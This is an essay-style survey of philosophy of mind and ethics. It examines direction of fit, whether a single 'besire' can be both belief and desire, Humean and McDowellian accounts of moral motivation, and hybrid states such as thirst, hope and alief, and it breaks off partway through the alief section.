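Fred's belief seems defective, which suggests that direction of fit may concern what ought to happen to a belief rather than what tends to happen to it. Lloyd Humberstone proposed an account of this kind in 1992. On his view, a state is a belief or a desire because of a further intention the person has about it. As Frost sets it out, someone who believes that p intends not to believe it if p is false, and someone who wants p intends that p be the case, given that she wants it. In Humberstone's notation, where B stands for believing, W for wanting and the condition follows the stroke, these intentions are Intend(¬Bp / ¬p) and Intend(p / Wp).

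Humberstone's account of wanting has trouble with desires that people disown. A man with a yen to drink a can of paint may have no intention of drinking it, even given that he wants to. Humberstone accepted that "intend" was too strong a word here but did not offer a better one. Frost also objects that the account is circular, because an intention already has the direction of fit that the account is meant to explain.

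Gregory (2012), in *Changing direction on direction of fit*, appeals to reasons instead of intentions. When a belief does not match the world, we have a reason to revise the belief, whereas a desire that does not match the world gives us a reason to change the world. Paar (2025), in *Normative Direction of Fit in Fitting Attitude Theories of Value*, quotes a more exact version for desire, on which a state is a desire that p if, when p is not the case, the state gives the person a "subjective reason" to make it the case. A subjective reason is roughly a reason from the person's own point of view. This account handles Fred's case well, because he has a reason to give up his belief if rain is on the way, whether or not he does. The driver has no such reason, because her road is dry.

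Sobel and Copp had already objected that any account of this type gets the order of explanation wrong. We think murder is wrong because of what murderers do, and it would be odd to say that certain killings are murders because they are wrong. Similarly, a belief ought to answer to evidence because it is a state of taking something to be true. Gregory's paper replies to them, and *Direction of Fit Accounts of Belief and Desire Revisited* (2010) also recommends a normative reading to rescue the metaphor. But the 2010 paper warns Humeans that they may have to give up more than they want to, because Kantians, who think reason can move us without a prior desire, can readily accept a normative reading too.

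A normative account ties desire less closely to action, since a desire for a beer can give a man a reason to get up even if he stays in his chair. But it does not seem to give us a new way to find out what he desires. We can't observe that one of his states gives him a reason to fetch a beer, and we would normally conclude that it does because we already had evidence that he wanted one.

Frost thinks we should drop the notion of direction of fit. Talk of two directions suggests that a single relation, such as "ought to fit", defines both states: in belief the mind ought to fit the world, and in desire the world ought to fit the mind. But Frost finds no single relation that works both ways. False beliefs are mistaken whatever they are about, while the claim that the world ought to match our desires needs exceptions for the curious murderer and many others. Smith himself, in a footnote, preferred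 to speak directly of patterns of dispositions. *In a Fitter Direction* (Milliken 2008) also recommends abandoning the metaphor, arguing that it ignores how complex the roles of belief and desire are.

In *Reconceiving Direction of Fit*, Archer keeps the notion but separates it from the question of when we should revise a state. Someone who assumes that p for the sake of argument represents things as being a certain way, as a believer does, but need not drop the assumption if p is false. Archer thinks beliefs and assumptions share a role in inference. From "The office door is shut" and "If the office door is shut, Professor Smith is away", we can infer that Professor Smith is away. We can't infer this if we replace the first sentence with the command "Shut the office door!" For Archer, beliefs are like assertions in this respect and desires are like commands.

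A person's inferences can be evidence of what she believes, even before she acts. Suppose a woman judges that she ought to keep a promise, and infers that a friend in the same position ought to keep his. Her judgement serves as a premise, which a mere desire to keep her promise could not do. The inference does not prove that she has a belief, because she could draw it from an assumption.

### Can one state have both?

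Smith's definition appears to rule out besires. A besire that p would be both a belief that p and a desire that p. When the person has a perception with the content that not p, her besire should tend to disappear, because it is a belief, and tend to persist, because it is a desire. No state can do both, and Smith calls the idea "plain incoherent".

Frost notices a gap in this argument. On the definition, a state may disappear or persist when contrary evidence appears, and it may dispose the person to act. A state can't both disappear and persist, but it could dispose someone to act and also disappear when contrary evidence appears. Smith has not explained why such a state couldn't exist. It would be odd, though, if the disposition and the contrary evidence concerned the same proposition p. If p were that the light is on, a woman in this state would be disposed to switch the light on only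 until she noticed that it was off.

The oddity disappears if the state has two contents. Little (1997) gave this now-standard reply in *Virtue as knowledge*, and Sergio Tenenbaum has also made it. Suppose a woman sees a man struggling with a heavy suitcase on the stairs and judges that helping him is right. If her judgement is a besire, it is belief-like towards the proposition that helping him is right and desire-like towards the proposition that she helps him. When she sees that she is not yet helping, the besire stays and disposes her to help. If she learns that he stole the suitcase, she loses the besire and, with it, her readiness to help. The besire never has to both go and stay, because these effects come from different discoveries.

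Bromwich (2009), in *Clearing conceptual space for cognitivist motivational internalism*, makes the same point with the belief that adultery is wrong. Someone who has this belief would give it up given a decisive reason to think it false. But the belief disposes her to be faithful and to condemn adulterers, not to make adultery wrong. Bromwich accepts that a state with both directions of fit towards one content would be incoherent, but observes that believers in besires need not propose one.

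Law thinks a state with only one content can have both directions of fit, provided that we understand direction of fit normatively. Suppose someone offers you a vast sum of money to believe that pixies are marching along the nearest wall, and you manage to believe it. The evidence gives you a reason to give up the belief, and the money gives you a reason to keep it. The example shows that different norms can support keeping and giving up the same state, but it is less clear that the state is desire-like. On Gregory's account, a desire that pixies march along the wall would give you a reason to get them to march there, whereas the money only gives you a reason to go on believing that they do.

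The two-content reply does not depend on Smith's definition, and it seems to work for Archer's account too. One mental state could not be both assertion-like and command-like towards the same proposition, since it would then both support and not support the same inferences. But a father who tells his daughter "It's bedtime" asserts that it is bedtime and commands her to go to bed. She can infer from his remark that it is past eight o'clock, if that is when bedtime is, but not that she is going to bed. If a single remark can assert one thing and command another, it is hard to see why a single mental state could not be assertion-like towards one proposition and command-like towards another.

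If anyone has a state with two contents, Smith's argument establishes only part of the Humean theory. The state of the woman on the stairs meets his definition of a desire that she help, because it persists when she sees that she is not helping and disposes her to help. Her case is therefore consistent with the claim that action always needs a desire. But her state also meets his definition of a belief that helping is right, so it would be a counterexample to the claim that the belief and the desire are always distinct.

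Bromwich goes further and argues that all beliefs can motivate, because believing something involves being disposed to act, think and feel as if it were true. Besires may then just be "plain old moral beliefs". If a colleague asked a researcher whether she knew that flatback turtles were endangered, she might shake her head, and later feel no surprise on reading that they were not endangered. She would then hardly seem to believe that they were. But a Humean can accept all this, because what the researcher does as a result of her belief still seems to depend on what she wants. She would have reason to nod only if she wanted to give her colleague an honest answer.

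Smith also objects to besires because people can apparently lose the motivation and keep the judgement. This objection questions whether anyone has such states, not whether they are possible. A besire with two contents escapes the charge of incoherence, but that gives us no reason to think that the woman on the stairs has one. A Humean will say that she believes that helping is right and has a separate desire to do what is right. Both accounts predict that she will start helping when she notices that she isn't, and that she will stop when she learns that the man is a thief. To explain her helping by a besire and not just redescribe it, we would have to find something that we should expect of her only if a single state played the roles of both belief and desire.

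## Why explaining a moral action by a besire can fail

Believers in besires have an attractive explanation of why the woman helps a man with his suitcase. They say that she saw he needed help, and that seeing this the way she did already included being moved to help him. If they are right, we don't need a separate desire to explain what she did.

### Seeing that someone needs help

McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, argues for such a view using the example of a kind person. A kind person reliably behaves kindly when the situation requires it, and does so for a reason, unlike a lioness who defends her cubs by instinct. The kind person's reason is that the situation requires it, so she must be aware that it does. McDowell concludes that kindness involves a reliable sensitivity to what situations require, which he calls a sort of perceptual capacity. It is enough if the kind person sees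 helping as the thing to do, even if she lacks the concept of kindness.

McDowell then argues that what the kind person perceives fully explains what she does. If the woman on the stairs had helped only because she also wanted a good reputation, we would not call her act kind. So her whole reason must have been that the man needed help. A Humean can accept this and still say that she wanted to help him, since wanting to help is not an extra incentive like wanting a good reputation. McDowell knows that his opponents will insist on such a desire, but he thinks that what she perceived was enough to explain her act.

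The obvious difficulty is that another person might see exactly what she saw and walk past. Something besides the perception would then have to explain why she helped. McDowell replies that the passer-by does not see quite what she sees. He may realize that he ought to help, but a desire to do something else, such as catch a train, clouds his appreciation of that fact. On this view, her perception is enough to explain why she helped, and only his failure to help needs a special explanation.

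McDowell's claim is about virtue, and he does not think that everyone who ignores the better reason has a clouded view of it. Following Aristotle, he distinguishes virtue from mere continence. A continent soldier weighs the danger against his reasons for staying at his post, feels tempted to run, and stays. For a courageous soldier, the danger is no reason at all to leave, because his reason for staying has "silenced" it. Both soldiers stay, but only the courageous one sees the situation clearly. So McDowell does not define clear perception as whatever leads to the right act. But the continent soldier's temptation to run is what reveals his clouded view, and that temptation is still a fact about his motivation.

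McDowell wrote before Altham introduced the word "besire". *Sensibility Theory and Conservative Complacency* (Ross and Turner 2005) interprets him as holding that moral judgements are besires, while *Virtue, Desire, and Silencing Reasons* (Sinhababu 2016) takes him to mean a perceptual capacity that does not include desire. David McNaughton's *Moral Vision* (1988) is one source of the idea that a single state can be like both a belief and a desire. Edwards cites it for the phrase "Janus-like state", after the Roman god with two faces. The besire explanation is strongest when combined with Little's point that such a state can have two contents. The woman's judgement then represents helping as right and moves her to help, and she needs no other motive.

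### Four combinations

The woman may or may not judge that helping is right, and may or may not have some inclination to help. The two theories explain the four possible combinations as follows.

| Judges that helping is right | Is moved to help | If moral judgements are besires | If belief and desire are distinct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Her judgement moves her | Her belief and a desire move her together |
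| Yes | No | This cannot happen | She has the belief but lacks the desire |
| No | Yes | Some other desire moves her | Some other desire moves her |
| No | No | She has no besire to help | She lacks the belief, and no other desire moves her |

The first combination fits both theories. So does the third, since someone who believes in besires can agree that people sometimes help because they hope for a tip. Only a case of judgement without motivation could decide between the theories. If someone judges that helping is right but has no inclination at all to help, that judgement is not a besire.

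### Losing the motivation and keeping the judgement

As Bromwich explains Smith's argument, anyone who believes in besires must claim that the belief-like and desire-like sides of a moral judgement could not be separated even in principle. Smith replies that in ordinary life some people make moral judgements without being motivated to act on them. Depression can remove people's motivation and leave their view of what is right intact. A depressed man may still agree that he ought to visit his mother in hospital but feel no inclination to go.

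Smith says the same about virtuous people. A Humean can say that having certain desires is part of being virtuous, which would explain without a besire why a virtuous woman is so reliably moved by what she knows to be right. And if her knowledge were a besire, she could not stop being moved by it without losing it. Smith finds that incredible, since anyone can suffer from weakness of will.

Bromwich objects that Smith only asserts that the judgement survives. We observe that depressed people say they ought to do things but are not moved to do them. Bromwich cites studies which found that depression also affects how people think, and that depressed people tend to view themselves, their surroundings and their future too negatively. So the man's judgement may have changed along with his motivation.

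Bromwich is right to ask for evidence, but these studies don't clearly favour besires. A man who judges himself too harshly is likely to be more convinced than before that he is failing his mother. If his judgement has weakened, we should expect other signs. For example, he might also no longer think that his brother ought to visit her.

In *Ethical Judgment and Motivation*, Faraci and McPherson (2017) discuss two other ways judgement and motivation could be more closely connected than they appear. The man may have some motivation to visit his mother, but too little for him to notice. Or depression may mask his disposition to go, just as packing a vase in a box keeps it from breaking although it is still fragile.

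Either could be true, but we would need a reason to think so. We know the packed vase is fragile because we know what it is made of. If the man has a weak motivation to visit his mother, he should be more likely to go when it takes almost no effort, such as when his brother offers to drive him from door to door. If he turns down every such offer and shows no other sign of wanting to go, the only reason to suppose he has a hidden motivation is that the theory requires one.

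A believer in besires could make the weaker claim that only some moral judgements are besires. Perhaps the man had a besire last year and now has a plain belief with the same content. Smith's argument does not exclude this, but the Humean account is simpler. On the Humean account, he lost a desire and kept a belief. The alternative is that he lost a besire and at once acquired a belief that he would express in the same words.

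### Equal conviction and unequal motivation

Even people who are more motivated than the depressed man can raise a problem for besires. Zangwill (2008) argues in *The indifference argument* that if motivation is essential to moral belief, the strength of a person's moral motivation should depend on how confident the person is. Two people who are equally sure that something is wrong would then be equally averse to doing it, and nobody would become less averse to doing it without also becoming less sure that it is wrong.

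Zangwill thinks ordinary experience contradicts both predictions. He once met a mercenary on holiday, an articulate and reflective man, who insisted that his work was genuinely wrong, not just what people call wrong, but was not much bothered by this. Zangwill regards the question as empirical, but says he could find no quantitative psychological research on it.

In *Against a Besire Theory of Moral Judgment*, Park (2013) reports Zangwill's example of two rational people who are equally sure that it is wrong to take bribes. One cares more about morality and refuses a bribe, while the other accepts one. If both have the same besire to the same degree, it is hard to see why they act differently.

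This is only a problem for besires if the second person's moral motivation is weaker. He might be just as averse to taking bribes but much greedier, so that his greed outweighed his besire. We would need other evidence to tell which. Suppose the two are officials with similar savings and debts who ask for the same pay to work weekends, so money seems to matter about equally to both. If one takes a bribe of $500 and the other turns down $5,000, they probably differ in how much they care that bribery is wrong.

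Park, who does not believe in besires either, thinks that a defender of besires has a good answer to Zangwill. If a besire is both a belief and a desire, it can have both a degree of confidence and a strength of motivation. The two officials are equally confident, but one has a stronger besire than the other, and the desire for money outweighs the weaker besire.

A single state could logically have two strengths that vary separately, just as a singer can change a note's pitch without changing its loudness. But a note with no loudness is not a note. Similarly, if an official's motivation could fall to nothing while he remained just as confident, his besire would be gone and he would have only a belief. So Park's answer leaves open the question that depression raised, whether a person can keep the judgement and lose all of the motivation.

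The answer also makes besires less useful as explanations. Both officials judge that taking bribes is wrong, so that judgment can't explain why only one of them refused. We have to add that his besire was strong, and we need evidence of its strength besides his refusal. If the evidence is that he generally cares more about doing right, a Humean will say that this caring is the separate desire that besires were supposed to replace.

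Edwards replies to Zangwill differently, suggesting that a besire could be a special kind of belief, one that can motivate without a desire but does not always do so. Suppose John sees a billboard about poverty in Haiti on Tuesday and judges that he ought to give money to Oxfam. He is eager to give, but his phone is dead. On Wednesday he still judges that he ought to give but is hardly moved. Edwards's suggestion is consistent with this change in motivation but does not explain it. If John had the same besire on both days, something else must account for his eagerness on Tuesday, perhaps the pictures on the billboard.

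### Thirst and morning coffee

Park defines a besire that p as a single state that consists of a belief that p and a desire to act as if p were true. In Park's own argument against besires, you are thirsty and believe that there is water in the refrigerator, so you want to open it. On the way, you find a bottle of water on the table and drink it. You no longer want to open the refrigerator, but you still believe that there is water in it. A single state can't both end and continue, so the belief and the desire were separate states.

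Park adds that the desire and the belief respond to different causes. How much you want to open the refrigerator depends on how much water your body lacks, while how sure you are that there is water in it depends on how well you saw it. Someone with poor eyesight who is terribly thirsty may be very keen to open the refrigerator but very unsure that there is water inside.

Most people who believe in besires can accept this, because they think only moral judgements are besires, and a belief about water is not a moral judgement. Bromwich can't give this reply, because she thinks all beliefs can motivate. But she could say that the belief disposes you to open the refrigerator when you are thirsty, and that you still have this disposition after drinking. If you became thirsty again and the bottle was empty, you would go to the refrigerator.

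To extend the argument to morality, Park needs a bodily change that reduces moral motivation without changing moral belief. Park mentions a study of rats in which activity in one brain region was involved in choosing between actions with different rewards. Park speculates that researchers may one day find a region of the human brain that is active when people are motivated to save a drowning child, but not when they merely believe that saving the child is right.

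A more modest example from Zangwill fits better. He says he cares less about morality before his morning coffee than later, because he cares less about nearly everything then. His moral beliefs do not seem to change when he drinks it. His evidence is introspection, and his friends have confirmed what he reports. This is weak evidence, and perhaps he is also less sure of his moral beliefs when half asleep. We could check by asking him at seven and again at ten how wrong it would be to break a particular promise, and seeing each time how much trouble he would take to keep it.

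### The boys and the newcomer

Simon Blackburn raises a different objection in *Ruling Passions* (1998). In his example, some boys at a boarding school tease a shy newcomer. We want to say that they see him accurately, as shy and easily frightened, but respond badly. Blackburn thinks we can't say this if moral judgements are besires, because then the boys' perception and attitude are inseparable. In Ross and Turner's version of the argument, a bully "just sees" that it is appropriate to tease the boy, and he can dismiss his critics as blind to something he sees.

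Ross and Turner broadly share Blackburn's noncognitivism but think this argument fails. The bully probably agrees that it is wrong to tease shy people, but other attitudes override this judgement when he meets the newcomer. In that case he needs a talking-to. If he really doesn't agree, we can try to change his moral sensibility through training, just as training can teach someone to hear jazz as more than noise. Blackburn would instead have to change the bully's general goals, which he too thinks are largely a product of culture. McDowell's view also gives the bully no good reason to ignore criticism, since what a person "just sees" depends on a sensibility that can improve.

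Edwards imagines a teacher who asks some boys why they are teasing a newcomer. They say that he looks down when people approach him, blushes easily and is quiet. The teacher can accept all this and still criticize their attitude. Edwards concludes that the teacher can distinguish the belief in a besire from the desire in it. But the boys' remarks are ordinary descriptions, and the beliefs they express need not be part of any besire. The teacher can accept those beliefs and criticize the boys' judgement that the newcomer is a suitable person to tease. This seems enough to answer Blackburn.

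It is still unclear what the besire explains. Suppose a kinder boy describes the newcomer in the same words but does not tease him. A believer in besires will say that the bullies see the newcomer in some way that the kinder boy doesn't. If the teasing is the only evidence for this, saying "they saw him as someone to tease" adds little to saying that they were willing to tease him.

### "He never fully believed it"

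Believers in besires often respond to apparent cases of judgement without motivation by denying that the person has the judgement. Little defends McDowell's kind of view in *Virtue as knowledge*, and Tenenbaum gives this response explicitly. Park quotes his claim that failures of motivation are "failures to fully grasp the content of one's moral beliefs", or else show that the person doesn't have the same kind of moral belief as a moral agent. Faraci and McPherson describe a related response, which goes back to R. M. Hare, that someone who says an act is wrong may only mean that other people call it wrong.

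These things do happen. A child can repeat that lying is wrong without much idea of why, and a cynic may say "wrong" with audible quotation marks. The difficulty comes when someone uses the response in every case, and has no evidence for it except the lack of motivation. Suppose a passer-by sees the man with the suitcase, says sincerely that it would be right to help, and has no inclination to do so. The discussion could then go like this:

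1. A believer in besires claims that anyone who fully believes that helping is right is moved to help.
2. We point out that the passer-by believes that helping is right and is not moved.
3. She replies that he does not fully believe it.
4. We ask how she knows, and she says that he would be moved if he did.
5. If she has no other ground, then being moved is her only test of full belief. Her original claim now says only that anyone who believes that helping is right, and is moved to help, is moved to help.

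Nobody could be a counterexample to this claim, because its defender will say that anyone who seems to judge without being moved lacks the judgement as well as the motivation.

The claim also no longer helps to explain what the woman on the stairs did. She told a friend that helping was right, which may be good evidence that she believed it, but the passer-by said so too. To explain why only she helped, we say that she believed it fully. Our only evidence that she believed it fully is that she was moved to help, and our only evidence that she was moved is that she helped. So saying that she believed it fully just restates that she helped and the passer-by didn't.

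Tenenbaum could still be right about what moral belief is. Perhaps being moved to do an act is part of fully believing that it is right, as being unmarried is part of being a bachelor. But then we can't explain why someone is moved by saying that they fully believe the act is right, just as we can't explain why a man is unmarried by saying that he is a bachelor.

Park asks what unmotivated people have, if not a moral belief. They think it is a belief, and Park thinks they know their own minds better than Tenenbaum does. Park also asks why a lack of motivation should count against a moral belief when it doesn't count against the belief that snow is white. Defenders could answer that moral beliefs are special in this respect, but that is the claim in dispute. Zangwill compares the defence to psychological egoism, the theory that everyone always acts selfishly. An egoist who hears of someone's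 generosity says that the person must have had a hidden selfish desire. Zangwill thinks that if the mercenary says he knows his work is wrong and doesn't care, we should normally believe him.

McDowell is in a somewhat better position than someone who relies on motivation alone, because he says that a contrary desire clouds the passer-by's view, and we can look for that desire. If the passer-by was hurrying to catch a train and then learns that it is cancelled, his view should clear and he should go back to help. A Humean would predict this too if the passer-by also had a weaker desire to help. But McDowell's explanation could turn out false, because we might find someone who is not moved and has no contrary desire. A listless person who sits on the stairs with nothing else to do, agrees that the man needs help, and does not stir would be a hard case for McDowell.

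### What would rescue the explanation

A believer in besires could avoid the circle with a separate test of whether someone fully understands that helping is right. On McDowell's account, a kind person has to recognize when someone's feelings matter, and also when another person's rights matter more. To test for this, we could describe new situations to people and ask what each one calls for and why, or change a detail and see whether they notice that it makes a difference. As Bromwich suggests, what people infer, expect and find surprising is also evidence of what they believe.

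We would have to give the test before finding out who is moved to help. The besire explanation predicts that everyone who passes will be moved. If the mercenary answered as well as the kindest people we know and still did not care, the prediction would be wrong. If people like him consistently misunderstood something that kind people understand, we would have discovered that they never fully believed it.

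A Humean also expects people who care less to notice less, so the test should not rely on what people happen to notice. In Sinhababu's view, a kind person notices a pedestrian with a broken leg much as a hungry person notices food, so a callous person may miss signs of pain that a kind person sees at once. To separate understanding from caring, we could pay people to identify signs of pain correctly. If a callous man can identify them all when paid, he can see what the kind person sees but usually doesn't bother. If he still misses them, McDowell's account looks better, although the man may only lack practice.

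Another kind of evidence for a besire would be that judgement and motivation arise and disappear together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people's motivation ordinarily follows their moral judgements, but a Humean also expects this of anyone who has a lasting desire to do what is right. A more informative test would be to change the motivation without first changing the judgement, and see whether the judgement changes too. If making a woman less inclined to help also made her less sure that helping was right, and restoring the inclination restored her confidence, a single state would start to look like a good explanation.

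Some psychological findings roughly support this. Faraci and McPherson summarize three kinds of evidence that the philosopher Jesse Prinz uses to argue that moral judgements consist of emotional attitudes. Moral thinking goes along with heightened emotion, inducing an emotion in people can alter their moral judgements, and people with unusual or reduced emotions tend to make unusual moral judgements. If Prinz is right, the connection between judgement and emotion follows from what moral judgements are, and we have evidence for it apart from the act we want to explain.

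The second finding is the most relevant because it concerns the effect of emotion on judgement, not the reverse. But it doesn't establish that emotion and judgement are one state. Fear can make a noise in the night seem more like a burglar, even though the fear and the belief about the burglar are distinct. An emotion also differs from an inclination to do a particular act, since a person can be upset by a beggar and cross the road to avoid him instead of helping. Evidence that moral judgement and motivation are separate states would come from people who lose the motivation but keep the judgement, as some patients with brain damage appear to.

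Even if judgement and motivation always occurred together, they might be distinct. Zangwill points out that if everyone necessarily had moral desires, every moral belief would come with motivation, yet motivation would not be part of what a moral belief is. So we would have to consider how closely changes in one match changes in the other. If they always weakened together, by the same amount and whatever the cause, it would be reasonable to posit one state rather than two.

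### The same charge against Humeans

Humeans can make the same mistake. If a Humean says the woman on the stairs must have wanted to do what was right, and his only evidence is that she helped, his explanation is no better than the besire explanation. If he attributes a desire to anyone who acts on a moral judgement, nobody could be a counterexample to his claim that action always needs a desire.

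Sinhababu answers by looking for other signs of desire in what people attend to and how they feel. A kind woman who tries to call an ambulance for the pedestrian will be impatient while her phone starts up and upset if it has no signal, but a callous bystander won't mind. The kind woman will also be more affected if she hears the pedestrian moaning than if she only sees him moaning behind a window, even though she believes the same things about his injury in both cases. She would be relieved to learn that he was an actor pretending to be hurt.

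If we observe these things before she does anything to help, we have evidence of her motivation that does not depend on her helping. But this evidence does not show whether her motivation is a desire separate from her belief, because a besire could also direct her attention, make her impatient and respond to the sound of moaning. To show that belief and desire are distinct in her case, a Humean needs evidence that one can change without the other. People like the mercenary and the depressed man might provide it.

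Sinhababu also argues that the Humean view is simpler. McDowell accepts that desire explains what hungry people do, but adds a special perceptual capacity to explain what kind people do. Humeans explain both with desire. They can even try to explain McDowell's courageous soldier, who gives the danger no weight. In Sinhababu's view, when people deliberate, they ignore what they know they won't act to get. The soldier knows he won't run, so he doesn't weigh the safety he would gain by running.

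This argument has some force as long as the two views predict the same behaviour. It would lose that force if the callous man could not identify signs of pain even when we paid him to, because McDowell's perceptual capacity would then explain something that desire does not.

Sinhababu's signs of desire can also count against a Humean. Suppose a man gets up at three in the morning to drive a neighbour to hospital because he thinks he ought to. He takes no satisfaction in it. When she rings to say that her sister will take her, he is neither relieved nor disappointed, and he never thinks about her again. A Humean may still be right that he had a desire to do his duty, and there might be other signs of it, such as guilt if he had stayed in bed. But if we look for such signs and find none, a Humean who insists that he must have had the desire is doing what Tenenbaum does when he says that an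 unmotivated person never fully had the belief.

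## Hunger, hope and alief as hybrid states outside morality

Each side in the debate about besires in ethics has a theory of moral judgement to defend, so hybrid states may be easier to assess outside ethics. Candidates include thirst, hope and the fear people feel on a glass floor. If even one of these is a single state that both represents the world and moves us, besires will look less like something invented to solve a puzzle about morality.

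### Hunger and thirst

One proposal is that hunger and thirst are perceptual experiences of what the body needs. On this view, when a woman feels thirsty after walking for three hours in the heat, her thirst represents her body as needing water, somewhat as her sense of balance represents her as leaning to one side. Her thirst also moves her to drink, and thirst is about as clear an example of a desire as we have. So if the proposal is right, some of our most ordinary desires are hybrid states, which makes it harder to object that hybrid states are extravagant or contrary to common sense.

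Thirst of this kind would escape Smith's charge of incoherence because it has two contents, that the woman needs water and that she drinks. But it isn't much like a belief. If a doctor tells her that her body has plenty of water, she may believe him and still be thirsty, just as two lines can still look unequal after we have measured them and found them equal. Thirst would be a hybrid of perception and desire, and so a besire only in a loose sense.

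We can have good evidence that the woman is thirsty before she drinks, since we know how far she has walked and how hot it is, but a Humean agrees that she is thirsty. He will say that the lack of water gives her an unpleasant sensation and a separate desire to drink. To decide between the two accounts, we would need to know whether the perception can occur without the desire. Suppose a seasick passenger has drunk nothing all day. His mouth is dry and he feels faint, but the thought of water revolts him. He seems to perceive his need without wanting to drink. A defender of the proposal could reply that he feels only dryness, not thirst. If her only reason for saying this is that he doesn't want to drink, she is reasoning like someone who says that an unmotivated person never fully believed that helping was right.

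Some philosophers, including Stampe and Tenenbaum, compare desires in general to perceptions of what is good. This would explain why temptation can outlast our better judgement, as an optical illusion does. Baker (2014), in *The Abductive Case for Humeanism over Quasi-Perceptual Theories of Desire*, argues that Humeans can explain most of the same facts equally well while assuming less. If every desire represents its object as good, small children and animals seem to have no desires, because they lack the concept of goodness. A defender might answer that a baby can see green without the concept of green. But Baker thinks pursuit and avoidance are not enough for us to say that a creature represents something as good. It would also have to show that it regards some ends as worth pursuing and others as not.

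On another version of the theory, desires aim at the good as beliefs aim at truth, and goodness is not part of what a desire represents. Baker finds this obscure, because belief and truth are the only uncontroversial example of such a relation. Beliefs and desires also differ in that "I believe it is raining, but it is false that it is raining" is barely intelligible, while "Smoking is not at all good, but I desire to smoke" merely sounds unwise. Comparing desire with perception can explain this difference, since we also say that a line looks longer but isn't. But the comparison does not explain why "Smoking is not at all good, but I intend to smoke" is just as intelligible, because an intention is not much like a perception. Baker does not regard any of these objections as decisive.

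The proposal about thirst is more modest, since a need for water is a bodily condition that a dog could presumably sense without any idea of goodness. But a question like Baker's still applies. If the only evidence that the dog represents its need is that it looks for water, then "it perceives that it needs water" adds little to "it is thirsty".

*Desire, disagreement, and corporate mental states* (2023) gives other reasons for thinking that desires only motivate. Thirst on a hot day can be painful, and it gets worse the more we picture a cold beer, whereas beliefs are usually calm. Desires also linger when we see no reason to act on them, as when a woman craves a cigarette but believes she has no reason to smoke. If her craving and her belief both represented what she has reason to do, it would be strange that states of these two kinds conflict so often. These are good reasons not to treat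 thirst as a kind of belief, but they have less force against treating it as a perception, because perceptions can also be vivid and conflict with what we believe.

### Hope

Hope is a more promising candidate for a besire, because it responds to evidence. In *A State of Besire* (2021), Fileva describes a self-published novelist who has sold 20 copies and hopes to win the Nobel Prize. His hope is groundless, as a belief might be, whereas we would not call a mere desire for the prize groundless. Yet hope also resembles desire, because events can fulfil or disappoint it.

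Fileva thinks hope has both directions of fit even if we define them, as Smith does, by what happens to a state when contrary evidence appears. Brown both believes and hopes that he will get a raise. When his boss tells him that he won't, he loses the belief, but he may go on hoping that she will change her mind. When his next pay cheque arrives without the raise, he loses the hope too. So hope can survive strong contrary evidence, as a desire does, but it ends when the evidence is conclusive, as a belief does. Unlike a moral besire, hope can have both directions of fit with only one content, because the evidence it survives is weaker than the evidence that ends it.

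However, many plain beliefs also persist against some evidence and yield to stronger evidence. A woman who believes her keys are in her bag doesn't give up the belief when she first feels around and can't find them, but she does once she has emptied the bag onto the table. Hope persists longer than belief usually does, but it is not clear why that should make a state desire-like.

A belief and a desire can also produce the pattern Fileva describes, if we allow for degrees of belief. Suppose Brown's credence that he will get the raise is 0.8, and falls to 0.05 when his boss says no. He no longer believes he will get it, but he still thinks it possible and still wants it, so we would expect him to keep hoping. When the cheque arrives, his credence falls to 0 and he stops hoping, though he may go on wishing he had got the raise. Fileva accepts that hope requires at least a belief that the thing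 is possible, and that the strength of a hope tends to vary with both credence and desire.

Fileva's main argument that hope is more than a belief combined with a desire uses the example of Vera and Alex, who are each given a lottery ticket. Both believe that they may win but probably won't, and both would like to win. Alex hopes to win. He keeps thinking about what he would buy, and he looks forward to the day of the draw. Vera does not hope to win, because the chance is so small and she doesn't want to be disappointed. Since they share the belief and the desire but only Alex hopes, Fileva concludes that hope is a distinct state.

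However, someone who puts the chance of winning at one in ten could truthfully say "I may win, but winning is unlikely", and so could someone who puts it at one in ten million. "I would like to win" is equally vague about how much the person wants to win. If Alex is more optimistic than Vera, or wants the money more, that difference already explains why only he hopes.

We can rule this out by supposing that both of them know the odds are one in a million and that each would sell the ticket for the same price. They still differ because Vera, as Fileva mentions, wants to avoid disappointment. Suppose a week of imagining what they would buy gives each of them 3 units of utility in pleasure. Losing after such a week reduces Alex's utility by only 1 unit, because he shrugs it off, but reduces Vera's by 5. Since they will almost certainly lose, the week of daydreaming has a net utility of about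 3 − 1 = 2 for Alex and 3 − 5 = −2 for Vera. This difference can affect what they let themselves think about even if neither works it out. They want the prize equally, but Vera has a stronger desire not to be let down.

If Alex and Vera are also equally afraid of disappointment, the remaining difference may be that Alex's mind keeps returning to the prize and Vera's doesn't. Sinhababu treats attention and pleasure at the thought of something as signs of how much a person desires it, so on his view Alex probably wants to win more than Vera does, even if they would sell their tickets at the same price. Someone who measures desire only by that price could say instead that hope consists of a belief, a desire and a habit of dwelling on the outcome. Neither description requires a single state that is both a belief and a desire. If Alex stopped dwelling on the prize and no longer looked forward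 to the draw, it would be hard to say in what sense he still hoped and Vera did not.

Fileva is right that wanting something and thinking it possible are not enough for hope. We can easily find evidence of hope apart from the action it explains. If Alex gets up early on the day of a prize draw, we can explain this by his hope without merely redescribing what he did, because he has been talking about the prize all week. But that evidence doesn't show whether his hope is one state or several.

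### Alief

The philosopher Tamar Gendler coined the word "alief" for a state she thinks explains much puzzling behaviour. One of her examples is the Grand Canyon Skywalk, a glass walkway that extends 70 feet from the canyon's rim, about 4,000 feet above the floor. A reporter saw one visitor grip the side with one hand and a guard's arm with the other, too frightened to move towards the middle. Gendler (2007) observes in *Alief and Belief* that nobody would step onto the glass without believing it would hold. She thinks visitors also have an alief, whose content is roughly that they are very high up and should get off.

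Gendler defines an alief as a state in which a representation, a feeling and a behavioural response are linked by association, so that they tend to become active together. On the Skywalk, these are the appearance of a cliff, fear, and a readiness to retreat. The view through the glass sets off all three, and the alief prompts behaviour without a desire. Gendler once left her wallet at home in New Haven and had to borrow cash from a friend at a meeting in Baltimore. While thanking him and explaining that she didn't have her wallet, she searched her bag for it so that she could put the money away.

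Gendler rejects some more familiar explanations. She was not deceiving anyone, and she had not forgotten where the wallet was, because she was talking about it at the time. She was also not checking in case it was in her bag after all. Similarly, a man who shrieks when a film monster slithers towards the camera does not leave the cinema thinking he was lucky that it stayed on the screen.

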